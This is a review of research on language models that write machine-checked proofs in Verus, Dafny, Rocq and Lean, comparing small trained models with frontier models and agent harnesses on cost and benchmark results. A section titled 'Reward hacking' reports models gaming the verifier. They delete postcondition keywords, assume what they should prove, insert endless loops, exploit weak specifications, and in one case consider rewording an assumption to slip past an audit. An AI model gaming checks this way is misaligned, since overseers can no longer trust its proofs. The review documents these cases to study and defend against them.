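For 100 samples on a system task, Di and colleagues paid an average of $0.17 for their small model, $3.39 for o4-mini and $8.04 for Sonnet 4.5. With debugging, the averages were $0.61, $16.93 and $39.24. Dividing by the success rates gives a cost per proved task of about $0.44 for the small model and $17.50 for Sonnet without debugging, and about $1.24 and $73 with it.

These figures overstate the saving because they include the cost of 100 Sonnet samples, although most of Sonnet's successes come from the first few. Sonnet reaches 39% with ten samples, the same share that the small model reaches with 100. If each model's samples all cost about the same, Sonnet's ten cost $0.80 per task, compared with $0.17 for the small model's 100. At a success rate of about 25%, one Sonnet sample costs $0.08 and ten small-model samples cost just under $0.02. The small model is roughly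 five times cheaper at equal success, rather than the 47 times that Di and colleagues calculate for equal numbers of samples. Their estimate also leaves out training, which took about 50 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

Two details of the set-up probably lowered Sonnet's scores. The researchers prompted every model directly, although an earlier study had found that Sonnet 4.5 writes better proofs in a coding agent. They also counted 47 system tasks as failures, apparently for every model, because the files were too long for Qwen.

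### Learning from counterexamples

*Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) introduces TopoVerus, a newer small model for Verus released in November 2026. It is built from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Given a failed proof and Verus's error message, TopoVerus writes a counterexample, which is a specific program state in which some claim in the proof is false. It then writes a short reason for the failure and a new proof. Training rewards the whole answer if Verus accepts the new proof, so a counterexample is rewarded only if the repair succeeds.

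Sun and colleagues give the example of a binary search for the place to insert a number into a sorted array. The search keeps two positions, low and high, and a faulty invariant requires every element from position high onwards to be greater than the target. In the array 1, 3, 5 with target 5, the search reaches a state where low and high are both 2, but the element at position 2 is 5, which equals the target. This counterexample shows that the range should start one position after high.

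Such a diagnosis works only if the proof already contains the simpler invariants that keep low and high within range. Without them, the model tends to describe states that do not violate the claim at all. Sun and colleagues therefore reward the model for writing invariants in a useful order. They work out which invariants depend on which from a verified proof of the same program and add a bonus:

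bonus = (share of the reference invariants written) × (share of dependencies in the right order)

An answer with four of five reference invariants and three of four dependencies in order would earn a bonus of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. In the paper's experiments, this bonus raised the success rate by 7.9 points compared with a reward based only on whether the verifier accepted the answer.

On 471 problems from seven Verus benchmarks, TopoVerus repaired 61.6% in one attempt and 72.2% in three. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the other systems, was 5.7 and 6.3 points behind. ObfsBench, whose programs have deliberately uninformative variable names, supplies 266 of the problems and so heavily influences the average. TopoVerus made its largest gains on ObfsBench and one other benchmark. Only 53 problems come from real systems, so the result is weak evidence about performance on system software.

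### Reinforcement learning in Dafny

The fullest study of small models in Dafny is *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token.

The models were trained on two tasks. In annotation repair, the original DafnyBench task, the model adds the missing annotations. In code generation, or vericoding, it writes the program too. In both tasks, the model works as an agent with up to 20 turns and can run Dafny, read the errors, execute its program and submit an answer more than once.

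A reward that only records pass or fail gives training little to work with. Ma and colleagues used a method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If a model has a 2% chance of success, all eight attempts fail about 85% of the time (0.98^8), and a pass-or-fail reward then treats them as equally bad. The researchers instead count how many obligations each attempt proves. They sort the obligations into five categories and compute

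Ω = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where r is the share of a category's obligations that the attempt proves and w is the category's weight. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has three postconditions and two safety checks, and an attempt proves everything except one postcondition. Then

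Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.78

A complete proof earns a bonus of 2 on top of Ω. The researchers take the list of obligations from the task and fix it before training, so a model gains nothing by adding easy claims of its own.

For code generation, Ma and colleagues also use a frozen model, already trained on annotation repair, to rewrite the annotations of each submission. They count the better of the original and rewritten versions.

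The table gives the share of held-out DafnyBench tasks that each model verified before and after training.

| Model | Repair, before | Repair, after | Code generation, before | Code generation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 10.5% | 22.6% | 13.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 26.6% | 51.6% | 43.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 38.7% | 53.2% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 36.3% | 51.6% | 41.8% | 50.0% |
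| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 67.4% | 76.7% | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | – | 92.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | – | 97.6% | – |

Training helped at every size, but the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters finished within a few points of each other. Ma and colleagues attribute this to all three writing correct invariants but running out of turns before finishing the proof. The 35-billion model was already well ahead before training and belongs to a later generation, so its lead is not purely due to size.

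After training, the 35-billion-parameter model verified 116 of the 124 code generation tasks, one more than Sonnet 4.6 and five fewer than Opus 4.7. Without its helper, it verified 110. On annotation repair, it verified 99 of 129 tasks, far behind Sonnet 4.6 with 117 and Opus 4.7 with 123. Being able to choose a program that is easy to prove probably helped its code generation score, and annotation repair does not allow this.

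The trained models' scores are also somewhat too high. The researchers tested each model on the held-out tasks every five training steps and reported its best result, so luck at one checkpoint can raise the score. A lead of one program over Sonnet 4.6 is therefore not evidence that the trained model is better.

The graded reward worked much better than the pass-or-fail reward on code generation, where the pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0%. On annotation repair, their results differed by two programs. Fine-tuning on finished reference proofs made the 35-billion-parameter model worse than it was before training, with scores of 53.2% on code generation and 60.9% on repair.

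Ma and colleagues also tested the trained 35-billion-parameter models on versions of HumanEval (a set of small Python exercises) in three languages. Neither model had trained on these tasks.

| HumanEval version | Trained on | Repair, before and after | Code generation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | DafnyBench | 54.5% → 70.0% | 67.9% → 92.4% |
| Python, with the Nagini verifier | SWE-Proof | 23.1% → 36.4% | 40.7% → 54.4% |
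| Rust, with Verus | DafnyBench | 9.5% → 13.1% | 17.2% → 36.6% |

Training on Dafny doubled the model's success at writing verified Rust, which that training did not include. Its annotation repair in Verus hardly improved, from 8 to 11 of 84 tasks. A developer who needs Verus proofs would still want a model trained on Verus.

### SWE-Proof and the limits of small models

Ma and colleagues trained on a second benchmark, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which adds formal specifications to the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified is a standard test in which a system has to fix real bugs in widely used Python projects. George Ma is the first author of both papers.

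One issue concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires the limits to be the tightest box around all the points:

- every point lies inside the box
- each of the four sides touches at least one point

Because proving every function that a fix calls would be impractical, SWE-Proof uses an axiom for each existing function, a short statement of what it does, and tests the axiom against the real function with generated inputs. It also checks that a correct fix verifies and that the original faulty code does not.

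The specifications are much longer than DafnyBench's, with a median of 117 lines against 16. The version that Ma, Zhang and colleagues used for training uses Nagini, a Python verifier that works much like Dafny. A Nagini proof must also track which parts of memory each function may read or change, often with definitions that several functions share.

The smaller models failed at almost all of these annotation repair tasks. On the 58 tasks held out for testing, the 1.7-billion-parameter model never solved one. The models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters peaked at one or two tasks (1.7% to 3.4%) and were back at zero when training ended. A longer run with the 14-billion model did not change its result. The 35-billion model's success rate rose from 3.1% to 68.8%.

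This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that a model can be too small for a verification task, since training that worked on textbook programs failed completely on realistic ones. It does not establish how large a model has to be, because the model that succeeded uses fewer parameters per token than the 4-billion-parameter model that failed. Other differences could also matter, since the successful model belongs to a newer generation, had twice as many attempts per task during training, and could write replies two to three times as long. The longer replies may be important because a reply has to contain a whole program, and SWE-Proof's programs are long.

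The size of the test is uncertain too. The 35-billion-parameter model's rates for repair and code generation on SWE-Proof are all multiples of 1/32 (3.1% is one task in 32 and 68.8% is 22). Most could not come from the 58 and 109 held-out tasks that Ma and colleagues describe, so they may have scored this model on 32 tasks. Even then, a rise from one task to 22 is far too large to be luck.

On code generation, the same model rose from 56.3% to 100%, compared with 95.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 97.3% for Opus 4.7. A perfect score on 32 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 91%, so this isn't evidence that the small model is better. Code generation is also easier than repair because it includes the 243 of 500 issues where Nagini proves the reference program without any annotations, while repair leaves them out.

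Verifying a Nagini program does not fix the bug, because the program only models the code that has to change. Ma and colleagues therefore trained the 35-billion-parameter model to also write a patch for the real project, which they graded with the project's hidden tests. The model fixed 72.5% of the 109 held-out issues, up from 59.6%. It verified the Nagini program for 88.1% of them, so for at least 15% the proof succeeded but the patch failed.

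A frontier model does better on the same kind of task. In the SWE-Proof experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of issues without a formal specification and 95.1% with a correct one. The small model's runs used different issues and tools, so the exact gap is unreliable. When Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit.

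### Outdated frontier baselines

Two earlier studies trained small models for Dafny and compared them with frontier models that are now several generations old.

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) describes a harness that discards invariants the verifier cannot prove and supplies eight general hints. One hint is to assert that an array equals the slice containing all of its elements, which Dafny does not always infer. With this harness and ten attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet verified 86% of DafnyBench. The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen models on 31,000 examples from the Claude models' attempts. With five attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model verified 68% of 197 held-out programs and the 14-billion-parameter model verified 70%.

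Ma and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, and reached only 51.6% with reinforcement learning. The test programs and harnesses differed, but the gap suggests that a strong teacher and a good harness can help a small model more than reinforcement learning with verifier feedback.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on a different task, writing both the specification and the annotations for a given Dafny program. On DafnyComp, a set of programs assembled from several functions that call each other, Dafny accepted the 14-billion-parameter model's output for 14.0% of programs in one attempt. The Claude model that wrote its training data scored 2.7%, and other general models scored close to zero. None of the models used agent tools.

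The table lists the strongest frontier model in each comparison.

| Small model | Date | Strongest frontier baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re:Form, 14 billion | 2025 | Claude, the model that wrote the training data | small model ahead |
| DafnyPro, 14 billion | January 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | small model behind |
| VeruSyn, 32 billion | February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ahead on small programs with 100 samples, behind on systems |
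| Ma and colleagues' Qwen3.6, 35 billion | October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | behind on DafnyBench, about level on SWE-Proof code generation |
| TopoVerus, 32 billion | November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ahead by about six points |

Better models have since replaced every baseline in the table. The TopoVerus comparison was the most outdated at publication, because Sonnet 4.5 was more than a year old when Sun and colleagues published. The small model's six-point lead shows that it beats the frontier models of late 2025, but those of late 2026 are almost certainly stronger. Ma and colleagues' comparison is the most informative, since Opus 4.7 was only slightly out of date in October. It also shows the small model furthest behind on writing annotations.

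### Reward hacking

Training against a verifier rewards anything that the verifier accepts, including answers that prove nothing. Di and colleagues found that small models are especially prone to such cheating, and that a model cheats more and more if its fake proofs stay in the training data. They give three examples from Verus:

- A model deleted the keyword that introduces the postconditions, so that Verus read them as preconditions. The proof could then assume what it was supposed to show.
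- A model told Verus to assume the postcondition just before the function returned.
- A model inserted an endless loop before the return statement. No result ever came back, so every claim about the result was true. Verus now requires each loop to name a quantity that shrinks on every pass, which closes this loophole.

Banerjee and colleagues saw a model change the program itself by initializing a variable to `a` instead of `a + 1`.

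The usual defence is an audit that compares the answer with the original task. Di and colleagues compare fingerprints of each function's specification in the original task and in the answer, and reject any answer that adds an assumption. Banerjee and colleagues strip the annotations from the answer and require the rest to be identical to the original program. Sun and colleagues give zero reward to any answer that changes more than the annotations.

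Ma and colleagues penalise cheating more than failure. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. An answer that alters the specification loses a point and the bonus, so it scores at most 0. One that assumes something it should prove loses three points and scores −2 or less, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing. At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of the models' submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit. The rate fell in every run, to almost zero for the 35-billion-parameter model.

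This fall is good evidence that the models stopped altering specifications, because the audit compares every clause with the original. It is weaker evidence about assumptions, because the audit checks for those by searching for a list of forbidden constructs. Ma and colleagues concede that the audit is only as good as the list. A list of forbidden keywords would miss a trick like the endless loop in Verus. In one logged episode, the model correctly identified the specification as impossible to satisfy and inserted an assumption. After the audit rejected the assumption, the model considered whether different wording would pass.

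An audit cannot help if the original specification is too weak. Max Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes such a case. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Dafny versions of programming exercises, and its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 out of 1. Many of the successes exploited weak specifications. One exercise, about packing cowbells into boxes, had a postcondition that required only a result of at least zero, so the model returned zero. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification contained a function that computed the answer, so the model called that function. The proofs were all valid, and the model had not altered the specifications or added assumptions.

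Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the tasks in the Vericoding benchmark and kept 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks, dropping those with unfaithful, leaky or trivial specifications. On the filtered set, the reward for the same kind of training peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. A 30-billion-parameter model with four attempts per task and access to the error messages ended at 31.1% verified. Most of that came from better first attempts, as only three of 320 sampled test runs succeeded after an initial failure.

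The problem is worst when the model writes the specification, as in Re:Form. When Yan and colleagues rewarded only Dafny's acceptance, the share of accepted answers rose while the specifications got steadily weaker, because the model left out any clause that was hard to prove. They added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Dafny checks this with the two soundness conditions that VERINA uses. The new reward stopped the specifications from getting weaker, though Dafny accepted a slightly smaller share of answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference specifications for the training programs, so where a reference was too weak, a weak answer could still earn the full reward.

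## Rocq: theorems from existing verification projects

Developers have used Rocq for large verification projects for about two decades, so researchers can test provers on theorems that people proved for their own purposes. The main benchmark of such theorems is CoqStoq. The first reference score on it was 32%, set by a small specialised model in December 2024. By October 2026, general models working as coding agents were proving around 90% of a sample of its theorems.

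### CoqStoq and Rango

Thompson, Fisher and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark and the prover in *Rango*. They collected the GitHub repositories whose main language was Rocq in November 2023 and kept the files that compiled with version 8.18. This gave 196,929 theorems with human proofs, of which 181,562 are for training. The test set has 10,396 theorems from 12 other projects. CompCert, a verified C compiler, supplies 59% of them, and the rest cover subjects including Huffman coding, set theory and the four-colour theorem.

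Rango is a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model that Thompson and colleagues fine-tuned on the training theorems. It writes one tactic at a time, and Rocq runs each tactic immediately. After an error, Rango starts the proof again, and it continues until it finds a proof or ten minutes have passed. Before each tactic, a search tool looks through the project for lemmas and finished proofs that might help. The relevance of a finished proof P to the current proof state s is

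relevance(P) = the largest similarity(s, sᵢ) over all states sᵢ in P

where the similarity depends on how many names two states share, with rare names counting for more.

One CompCert theorem states that if a mapping f relates one memory value to a second, and g relates the second to a third, then the combined mapping relates the first to the third. The search found an earlier proof of the same fact for ordinary values. Rango copied the opening of that proof, then used the earlier theorem as a lemma to finish.

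Rango proved 32.0% of the test set on a single consumer graphics card. Tactician, an older tool that reuses tactics from similar proof states and has no language model, proved 24.8%. On a sample of 500 theorems, Rango fell from 30.0% to 20.4% without the retrieved proofs, but only to 29.0% without the retrieved lemmas. A version shown only the text before the theorem in the same file proved 31.3% of the test set, so much of the benefit of retrieval came from having nearby proofs to imitate.

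### Rango and GPT-4.1 on the same theorems

Later papers often quote Rango's 32% without rerunning Rango. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reran it alongside its own agent, AutoRocq, which LemmaNet later extended for NTP4VC. AutoRocq uses GPT-4.1 and, like Rango, works one tactic at a time, but it reads Rocq's error messages, keeps a tree of the open goals and can search for lemmas when needed.

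| Theorems | AutoRocq | Rango |
|---|---|---|
| 1,717 from CoqStoq's test projects | 48.0% | 41.6% |
| 641 proof obligations from C programs | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| 60 about Linux kernel functions | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Rango also beat PALM and Copra, two other tools that use GPT-4.1, on the CoqStoq theorems, but Copra beat it on the C obligations. Tu and colleagues attribute Rango's decline to its training data, since the C obligations look very different from CoqStoq's theorems. Nearly half of the C obligations have more than 100 terms, compared with under 1% of the CoqStoq theorems in the test.

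One proof obligation from C code requires proving that an integer between −9 and 10 whose square is at least 100 must be 10. Rango failed to prove it. AutoRocq searched the library for lemmas that compare two products and found one about squares. It finished the proof in under three minutes, after 48 failed tactics, while a Rocq expert took 20 minutes.

Tu and colleagues also replaced Rango's model with GPT-4.1 and tested this version on 70 of the C obligations. It proved 11.4%, compared with 44.3% for AutoRocq, which they take as evidence that AutoRocq's lead comes from the agent and not from a stronger model. Rango's own model had proved 21.7% of the full set, and the 70 obligations were probably easier than average, because AutoRocq did much better on them than on the full set. The specialised 1.3-billion-parameter model was therefore probably better than GPT-4.1 at predicting Rango's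 next tactic.

### Planning and self-review

*On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) presents ReCent-Prover, which tries CoqHammer on each goal before asking a language model for tactics. It adds two steps to the usual loop. The model writes a plan in English, and a search tool finds lemmas whose English descriptions match the plan. The model also reviews its risky tactics, such as induction, because Rocq can accept a step that makes the goal impossible to prove.

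One example is a theorem about the alignment of a list of data items laid out in memory from a given position. The model fixed the position before starting an induction on the list. Rocq accepted this, but the induction hypothesis then applied only to the original position, and the remaining goal needed it for the position after the first item. On review, the model corrected this by starting the induction before fixing the position.

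With o4-mini, ReCent-Prover proved 138 of 200 randomly chosen CoqStoq theorems (69.0%). CoqHammer alone proved 55, and CoqHammer with o4-mini but without the two new steps proved 118, so most of the improvement over CoqHammer came from adding a capable general model. In a smaller test with MiniMax-M2.5, an open general model that uses about 10 billion parameters per token, ReCent-Prover proved 61 of 100. Sun and colleagues report 52.5% for ReCent-Prover and 36.5% for Rango, but they took Rango's results from another paper.

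### Open models with and without tools

Open models do very badly on these theorems without a harness. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026) gave six open models one attempt at each of 100 CoqStoq theorems in August, with no tools or error messages. No project supplied more than ten of the theorems.

| Model | Parameters | Proved, of 100 |
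|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 8 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | 16 billion | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35 billion | 0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | 0 |
| Three standard automatic tactics | none | 7 |

These scores are weak evidence about the models' reasoning. Each answer was limited to 4,096 tokens, and 98 of Qwen's 100 answers were cut off at that limit. All of GPT-OSS's answers and most of Mistral's were cut off or contained syntax errors. No model proved any of the 23 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

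RAIN, an agent that Zhou, Li and colleagues released in October (*RAIN*, 2026), provides what those models lacked. The model can search and read the project, rewrite the whole proof and run Rocq any number of times within 30 minutes. Rocq's ordinary command-line error does not display the goal that caused it, so RAIN reruns the proof up to that point and returns the goal and its hypotheses. Rocq also stops at the first error, so RAIN temporarily skips the failed branch to look for errors in later ones.

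Zhou and colleagues ran RAIN and several general coding agents ten times on each of 100 randomly chosen CoqStoq theorems.

| Model | Agent | Average success per attempt | Proved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 94.7% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | RAIN | 92.7% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RAIN | 89.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 85.7% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | RAIN | 36.7% | 55% |
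| Qwen3.5-Flash | Claude Code | 24.2% | 51% |

For the strong models, the choice of agent barely affected the success rate, but RAIN was cheaper. RAIN with DeepSeek cost an average of 1.4 cents per theorem, about half as much as Claude Code. RAIN with GPT-5.4 cost about 52 cents per theorem, and its success rate was only three points higher.

The agent mattered more for the weakest model. For Qwen3.5-Flash, Zhou and colleagues cite the model card of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which proved no theorems in the August test. The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token and has no special training in Rocq, yet its average success rate per attempt in RAIN was slightly higher than Rango's success rate on the full test set. The samples differ, so the two are best treated as roughly equal.

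Zhou and colleagues reran PALM with DeepSeek, and it proved 61 of 93 theorems after 40 attempts at each. RAIN proved 84 of the same 93 with one attempt at each. Zhou and colleagues did not run Rango.

Long proofs are still harder for RAIN. With DeepSeek, it succeeded on 95.7% of attempts when the human proof had at most 30 steps, and on 51.8% when the human proof was longer. Only 11 of the 100 theorems had these longer proofs, so the overall score depends mainly on short proofs. In one set of ten runs, the five theorems that RAIN never proved all came from the four-colour project, which uses its own compact proof style.

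### Quarry: choosing lemmas for a hammer

Quarry, which Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Planning to Hammer*, introduced in June, divides the work differently. A general model splits the theorem into lemmas, as Goedel-Code-Prover does, but CoqHammer proves most of the lemmas. For each goal, the system works as follows:

1. CoqHammer tries to prove the goal directly, for up to 30 seconds.
2. If it fails, the model proposes eight splits, each with a list of lemmas and a proof of the goal that uses them.
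3. Rocq checks each proof with the lemmas taken as given.
4. A scoring formula ranks the splits that pass. Quarry takes the best one and treats each of its lemmas as a new goal.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about graphs. The degree of a node is its number of neighbours, and Δ(g) is the largest degree in the graph g. Suppose Δ(g) = n, and v and x are two different nodes of degree n that are not neighbours. The theorem states that removing x leaves the largest degree unchanged:

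Δ(g − x) = n

Removing a node cannot raise any other node's degree, so Δ(g − x) ≤ n. Since v was not a neighbour of x, it still has n neighbours, so Δ(g − x) ≥ n.

GPT-5.2 found this two-part argument in all eight of its direct attempts, but Rocq rejected every one. The proofs cited lemmas that did not exist, left gaps or confused two kinds of number. CoqHammer also failed on the whole theorem. Quarry's chosen split has four lemmas, and the scoring formula gives each a predicted difficulty:

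| Lemma | Predicted difficulty |
|---|---|
| Removing a node does not raise the largest degree | 0.12 |
| Removing x changes the neighbours of other nodes in a predictable way | 0.34 |
| Removing x does not change the degree of v | 0.38 |
| The largest degree is at least the degree of any node | 0.51 |

A split's score is the difficulty of its hardest lemma, here 0.51, because the whole attempt fails if one lemma can't be proved. Quarry rejected another split that scored 0.89. In the 0.51 split, CoqHammer proved the easiest lemma directly, and Quarry split the other three again.

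The difficulty of a lemma ℓ is a weighted sum,

d(ℓ) = θ · φ(ℓ) + β

where φ(ℓ) is a list of 28 simple measurements, such as the length of the goal and the number of hypotheses. Zhang and colleagues learned the weights θ from 200 theorems in other projects, by recording which splits led to a complete proof and which did not. Unlike Goedel-Code-Prover, Quarry does not test its lemmas on random inputs, because many Rocq definitions cannot be run. A false lemma that looks easy can therefore waste the only split that Quarry tries for a goal.

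Zhang and colleagues compared Quarry with other systems on 100 theorems from CoqGym (an older collection of Rocq projects), 100 from a graph-colouring project and 58 problems translated from Verus. Each system had ten minutes per theorem.

| System | CoqGym, of 100 | Graph colouring, of 100 | From Verus, of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer alone | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 writing whole proofs | 45 | 31 | 1 |
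| Cobblestone | 38 | 35 | 1 |
| PALM | 48 | 39 | 2 |
| Quarry without CoqHammer | 41 | 23 | 5 |
| Quarry without ranking | 51 | 49 | 7 |
| Quarry | 55 | 52 | 9 |

Every system in the table uses GPT-5.2 except CoqHammer on its own. Quarry's lead over PALM and Cobblestone therefore comes from its harness, which determines how it uses the model and the hammer. GPT-5.2 isn't specialised for proof, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training a model for proof. Rango has results only for the problems from Verus, and it proved one of them. It is unclear whether Rango ran with its own model, because Zhang and colleagues state that every baseline that calls a language model used GPT-5.2.

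CoqHammer contributes much more to Quarry than the ranking does. Over the three sets, Quarry found 47 fewer proofs without CoqHammer and nine fewer without the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a cheaper model, the totals varied by one to three theorems per set from run to run, so the benefit of ranking is only slightly larger than this noise. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 added seven proofs.

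Quarry also cannot revise its proposals after a failure, which RAIN can. Nobody has run the two on the same theorems.

### Testing on projects newer than the model

Public Rocq projects, including their proofs, are very likely in the training data of every recent general model. CompCert and the four-colour proof, for example, have been online for many years. A high score on CoqStoq could therefore come partly from memorised proofs.

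Thompson and colleagues removed from Rango's fine-tuning data any file that shared a theorem statement with the test set, but the test projects could have been in the pretraining data of the model they started from. They therefore also tested Rango on two projects that first appeared on GitHub after that model's training data ended. Rango proved 30.1% of 1,171 theorems, close to its 32.0% on CoqStoq. Tactician, which has no pretrained model and so cannot have memorised anything, rose from 24.8% to 28.3%. Rango thus proved 29% more theorems than Tactician on CoqStoq but only 6% more on the newer projects. Pretraining on the test projects may have helped Rango on CoqStoq, but its lead also varied widely between CoqStoq's own projects.

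Whether a project is new depends on the model being tested. One of those two, PnVRocqLib, dates from 2024. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare RAIN with Cobblestone, and RAIN proved 68 of 71 theorems while Cobblestone proved 38. By 2026 the project could easily have been in DeepSeek's training data, so this result has the same weakness as one on CoqStoq.

They therefore ran a separate test on Parcas, a Rocq project about the running time of parallel programs. Its repository first appeared on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model in the test. On 100 randomly chosen theorems, the average success rates per attempt were:

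- RAIN: 93.3%
- OpenCode: 90.1%
- Claude Code: 88.4%

All three are slightly higher than the same agents' scores on CoqStoq. If memorised proofs explained most of the CoqStoq results, the scores should have dropped sharply on Parcas. This is strong evidence that the model can prove theorems in a project it has never seen, but weaker evidence that memory adds nothing on CoqStoq, because Parcas may be easier. Running CoqHammer or Tactician on both sets would have measured their difficulty independently of memory. Zhou and colleagues also tested only DeepSeek on Parcas, so the GPT-5.4 scores have not been checked for memorisation in this way.

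The C proof obligations in Tu and colleagues' test have no published proofs either, and both AutoRocq and Rango did worse on them than on CoqStoq. But these obligations are also much longer, so the drop doesn't show how much remembering published proofs had helped on CoqStoq.

### The missing large Rocq prover

Rango's model, with 1.3 billion parameters, is the only language model trained for Rocq in any of these tests. Neither these studies nor Xu and colleagues' NTP4VC tests include a Rocq equivalent of Goedel-Prover-V2 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

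One reason may be that developers of specialised provers have competed mainly on mathematics problems, most of which are in Lean and share one large library. Rocq projects are also harder to combine, because each depends on particular versions of Rocq and its libraries. The tests described here used versions from 8.10 to 8.20, and when Zhou and colleagues moved PALM to a newer version, they could not reliably test it on seven of their 100 theorems. A shortage of proofs is probably not the main reason, because CoqStoq's training set has 181,562 theorems, more than the 151,000 proof examples that Li and colleagues used to train Goedel-Code-Prover.

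The gap limits what can be concluded about specialised training from the Rocq results. Rango, at 32%, and RAIN, at 90%, differ in model size, model age, training and the feedback the model receives. In the one test that ran GPT-4.1 in Rango's harness, the small trained model probably did better. A direct test would fine-tune a newer small model on CoqStoq and run it in an agent such as RAIN. Qwen3.5-Flash would be a natural candidate, since its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved a lot in Dafny when Ma and colleagues trained it.

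## EasyProver and AEGIS: a frontier model with proof tools and no extra training

EasyProver gives a frontier model better tools instead of fine-tuning it. Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, ran it on Anthropic's Fable 5 without a second model trained to guide the search or a private collection of proofs. It resolved every task in VERINA and AlgoVeri and all but three in NTP4VC. Because these benchmarks could no longer measure its limits, the researchers built a harder one, AEGIS, and EasyProver proved about half of the AEGIS statements they tried.

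### Agents that delegate

A run starts with one agent, Fable 5 in a loop of calling tools and reading the results. It can edit files, run commands in a sandbox, display Lean's open goals, search for lemmas and try several tactics at once. It can also launch agents with the same tools, which can launch agents of their own.

Each sub-agent starts with an empty context and a private copy of the project. The parent might ask one to prove a helper lemma and another to try a different strategy for the whole theorem. A sub-agent returns a finished proof, a counterexample or a partial finding, which the parent sees at its next turn while the other sub-agents keep working. In EasyProver, the model reads these results and decides which approaches to continue, change or drop, whereas Goedel-Code-Prover and Quarry use a formula to decide which split of a goal to pursue.

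Much of the design keeps the parent's context short. A sub-agent may make dozens of tool calls to prove a lemma, but it returns only the lemma, so the failed attempts never reach the parent. Similarly, the tactic prober runs many candidate tactics on one goal in parallel and reports only the one that succeeds. In the paper's example, the successful tactic is about 30 tokens long, while the records of all the trials total about 30,000 tokens.

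The hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents, with up to 64 running at a time. A single machine can't run Lean for that many, so the researchers built a shared service, InfiniLean. Agents send it Lean source rather than a file path, so any server in the pool can check any proof. The servers keep Lean's mathematical library loaded, since loading it takes tens of seconds. With the library loaded, checking a proof takes about 0.2 seconds.

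EasyProver can't change the theorem's statement, but it may prove either the statement or its negation. When an agent reports a proof, the system copies it into the solution file and checks it again, undoing the change if the check fails. The final test uses comparator, the strict checker described earlier, with a list of permitted axioms. The run ends as soon as one proof passes.

### Results on four code benchmarks

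In their results table, Ganguly and colleagues set EasyProver's resolved rate beside Goedel-Code-Prover's proof rate, with a label to mark the difference. Counting Goedel-Code-Prover's refutations as well gives a fairer comparison:

| Benchmark | Tasks | EasyProver, resolved | Goedel-Code-Prover, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 189 (100%) | 153 (81.0%) |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 77 (100%) | 62 (80.5%) |
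| CLEVER | 161 | 113 (70.2%) | 97 (60.2%) |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 597 (99.5%) | not tested |

On this measure EasyProver leads by 10 to 20 points. The comparison is most reliable on VERINA, which supplies the programs. AlgoVeri supplies only specifications, and CLEVER has reference programs for only some of its problems, so the two systems may have worked on different code on those benchmarks.

EasyProver resolved 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that translate to its version of Lean, which is 79.0% of those tasks and 70.2% of all 161. Ganguly and colleagues don't explain why the other 30 translated tasks were unresolved. CLEVER's many faulty specifications don't obviously explain it, since EasyProver could have refuted a false statement.

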